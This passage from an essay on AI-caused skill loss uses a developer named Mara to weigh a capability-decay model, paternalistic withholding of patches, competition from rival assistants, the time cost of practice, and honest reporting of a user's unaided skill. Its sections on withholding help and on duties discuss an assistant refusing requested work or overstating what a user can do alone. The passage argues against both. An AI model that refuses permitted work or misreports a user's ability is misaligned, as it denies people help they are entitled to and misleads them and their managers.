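The figure comes from a simulation of 100 artificial people whose capability, *H*, runs from 0 to 1 and starts at about 0.8. With a highly capable AI and no required practice, *H* ends at 0.159. With 20% practice it ends at 0.305, which is 92% higher but still more than 60% below the starting level. It is also well below 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient. Only the 40% rule leaves *H* above that level, at 0.528.

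The model resembles the one by Huang and Vishnoi, with learning from practice and forgetting through delegation. Its equation for capability is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where *D* is the share of tasks delegated, α the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting, and ε a small number that allows some relearning from nothing. If someone always does 20% of tasks alone, *H* settles at roughly 1 − 4β/α. It would be about 0.6 if forgetting were a tenth as fast as learning, and about 0.2 if it were a fifth as fast. Whether 20% is enough therefore depends on a ratio that nobody has measured for debugging.

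Park and colleagues fitted the speed of forgetting to data from four fields, but they used only one result per field, so the model was bound to fit. The 17% gap in the Turkish trial was an average difference between groups, and each exam tested what students had just practised, but Park and colleagues treat the gap as a decline that built up over four sessions.

Park and colleagues tested the model more thoroughly against mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The fit was close, but many other things changed in those countries over the same two decades. The researchers say the evidence supports their rates of decay but not the model's structure, which includes the sudden collapse it predicts when AI becomes good enough. Their equation also implies that a lost skill is nearly impossible to recover, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence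 that people relearn old skills quickly.

The proposal is still a reasonable starting point for an experiment. Mara could work on 10 of her 50 bugs each month alone, and the assistant could adjust the number after seeing whether her score rises, falls or stays the same.

### Is withholding help paternalistic?

If Mara asks for a patch, refusing it for her own good would be paternalistic. Giving her a hint first, and the patch if she asks again, is milder, but it still makes her ask twice for something she is entitled to. It can also backfire, as in earlier research cited by *Designing Against Deskilling*, where withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them rely on the system more.

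The best reply is to let Mara control the setting. LookOut's users could set the costs themselves, or choose one probability at which it would ask and another at which it would act. Mara could tell her assistant never to give hints when a customer is waiting, or to ask about practice at most once a month. A default of hints doesn't have to be oppressive either. In the fractions experiment, people who got neither feedback nor the points scheme asked for the full answer on only 18% of problems, although it was always available. They had no deadlines, though, so Mara would probably override the default far more often.

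The assistant should also give her answers more weight than they get under the rule. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and she says, "Just fix them." If people who have made an informed choice are nine times as likely to say this as people who don't want the loss, *p* falls to 0.1 and the assistant should do the task. If they are only twice as likely to say it, *p* falls to 1/3 and the rule would require the assistant to ask again, which would be nagging. Her answer is evidence about what she wants, but it is also a decision about her own skill. Once she has seen the scores and answered, the assistant should do as she says and raise the subject again only if something important changes.

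This reply works only if the skill is Mara's own business. If patients depend on it, her employer can reasonably require her to practice it as a condition of being on call. The employer should set that requirement openly and give her time to meet it, rather than leave the assistant to impose it through hints.

### Would people switch to a less demanding assistant?

Liu and colleagues describe current AI systems as optimised for instant and complete answers. A developer that withholds answers may therefore lose users to one that doesn't, and those users would lose the skill anyway. The Turkish trial can't show how many would leave, because classroom staff kept students from using other websites or applications.

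The rule changes a lot if hints make people switch to a rival that supplies finished patches. Suppose a share *q* of the people who don't want to lose a skill would switch. The penalty for hints when the loss is unwanted then rises from 2 to 2(1 − q) + 10q, or 2 + 8q. If *q* is above one quarter, asking is better than giving hints for any *p*. A developer that expects many users to leave should therefore prefer questions and feedback, which leave the patch available.

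Developers can also offer practice as an option, as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do with learning modes that emphasise guiding questions. Because people choose these modes, they drive few users away, but they also don't reach anyone who hasn't noticed a decline. Feedback could help someone like Mara see when such a mode might be worth trying. A school or employer could also set the same terms for every assistant it allows, so that the least demanding one would no longer have an advantage.

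### The time that practice takes

If Mara saves ten minutes on each bug she delegates, fixing ten a month herself would use up 20 of the 100 hours a year she had saved. Customers would also wait longer for any bugs she failed to fix. This isn't worth it for someone who has no use for the skill, and she should be free to decline.

Someone who does want the skill will find it easier to set aside time for practice in advance than when a bug arrives. Mara will nearly always have a good reason to hand over any particular bug. She could agree beforehand with the assistant, and with her manager if she practices during work hours, on how many bugs she will fix herself, which kinds, and when she can skip one. Park and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. An agreement with Mara should likewise schedule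 practice for quiet weeks and exclude urgent bugs.

The agreement should also have an end date. After three months, say, the assistant could show her how much time and effort the practice had taken and whether her unaided score had changed. She could then renew it, change it or drop it. Without an end date, the practice would either continue after she had stopped caring about it or lapse after a long run of exceptions.

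### Duties that don't depend on the reading

Whatever the value of *p*, the assistant should not overstate what Mara can do alone, and it should keep it possible for her to return to working without it.

Overstating her ability is harmful under every reading. If she has declined, it leaves her without support she needs. If she is choosing whether to delegate, it hides some of what she would lose by doing so, and if the assistant has harmed her, it hides the harm. The assistant should therefore keep her aided and unaided results separate and never count a bug it fixed as evidence of her skill. It should say when it last saw her work alone and on how many bugs, and become less certain as that evidence ages. If her manager asks whether the team could cope with an outage, the assistant should not offer a 90% success rate achieved with its help. It can explain why that figure is the wrong one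 without revealing her personal score.

The assistant should make sure that Mara could resume the work, or pass it to another person, without first having to untangle what the assistant has done. It should keep the manual tools and instructions working, and avoid changes to the code that only it can maintain. A colleague may need this if Mara's loss of skill is permanent, and it leaves her free to change her mind if she is happy to delegate. Neither duty requires her to practise or to wait for a patch, so the assistant can start on both before it asks her anything.

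The other duties depend on which interpretation of her skill loss is correct, and they need more evidence. If practice won't bring the skill back, she should get permanent extra support. If she chose the loss knowingly, the assistant should give her finished patches without further questions. If the assistant's design or the employer's rules caused the loss, she should get paid retraining.
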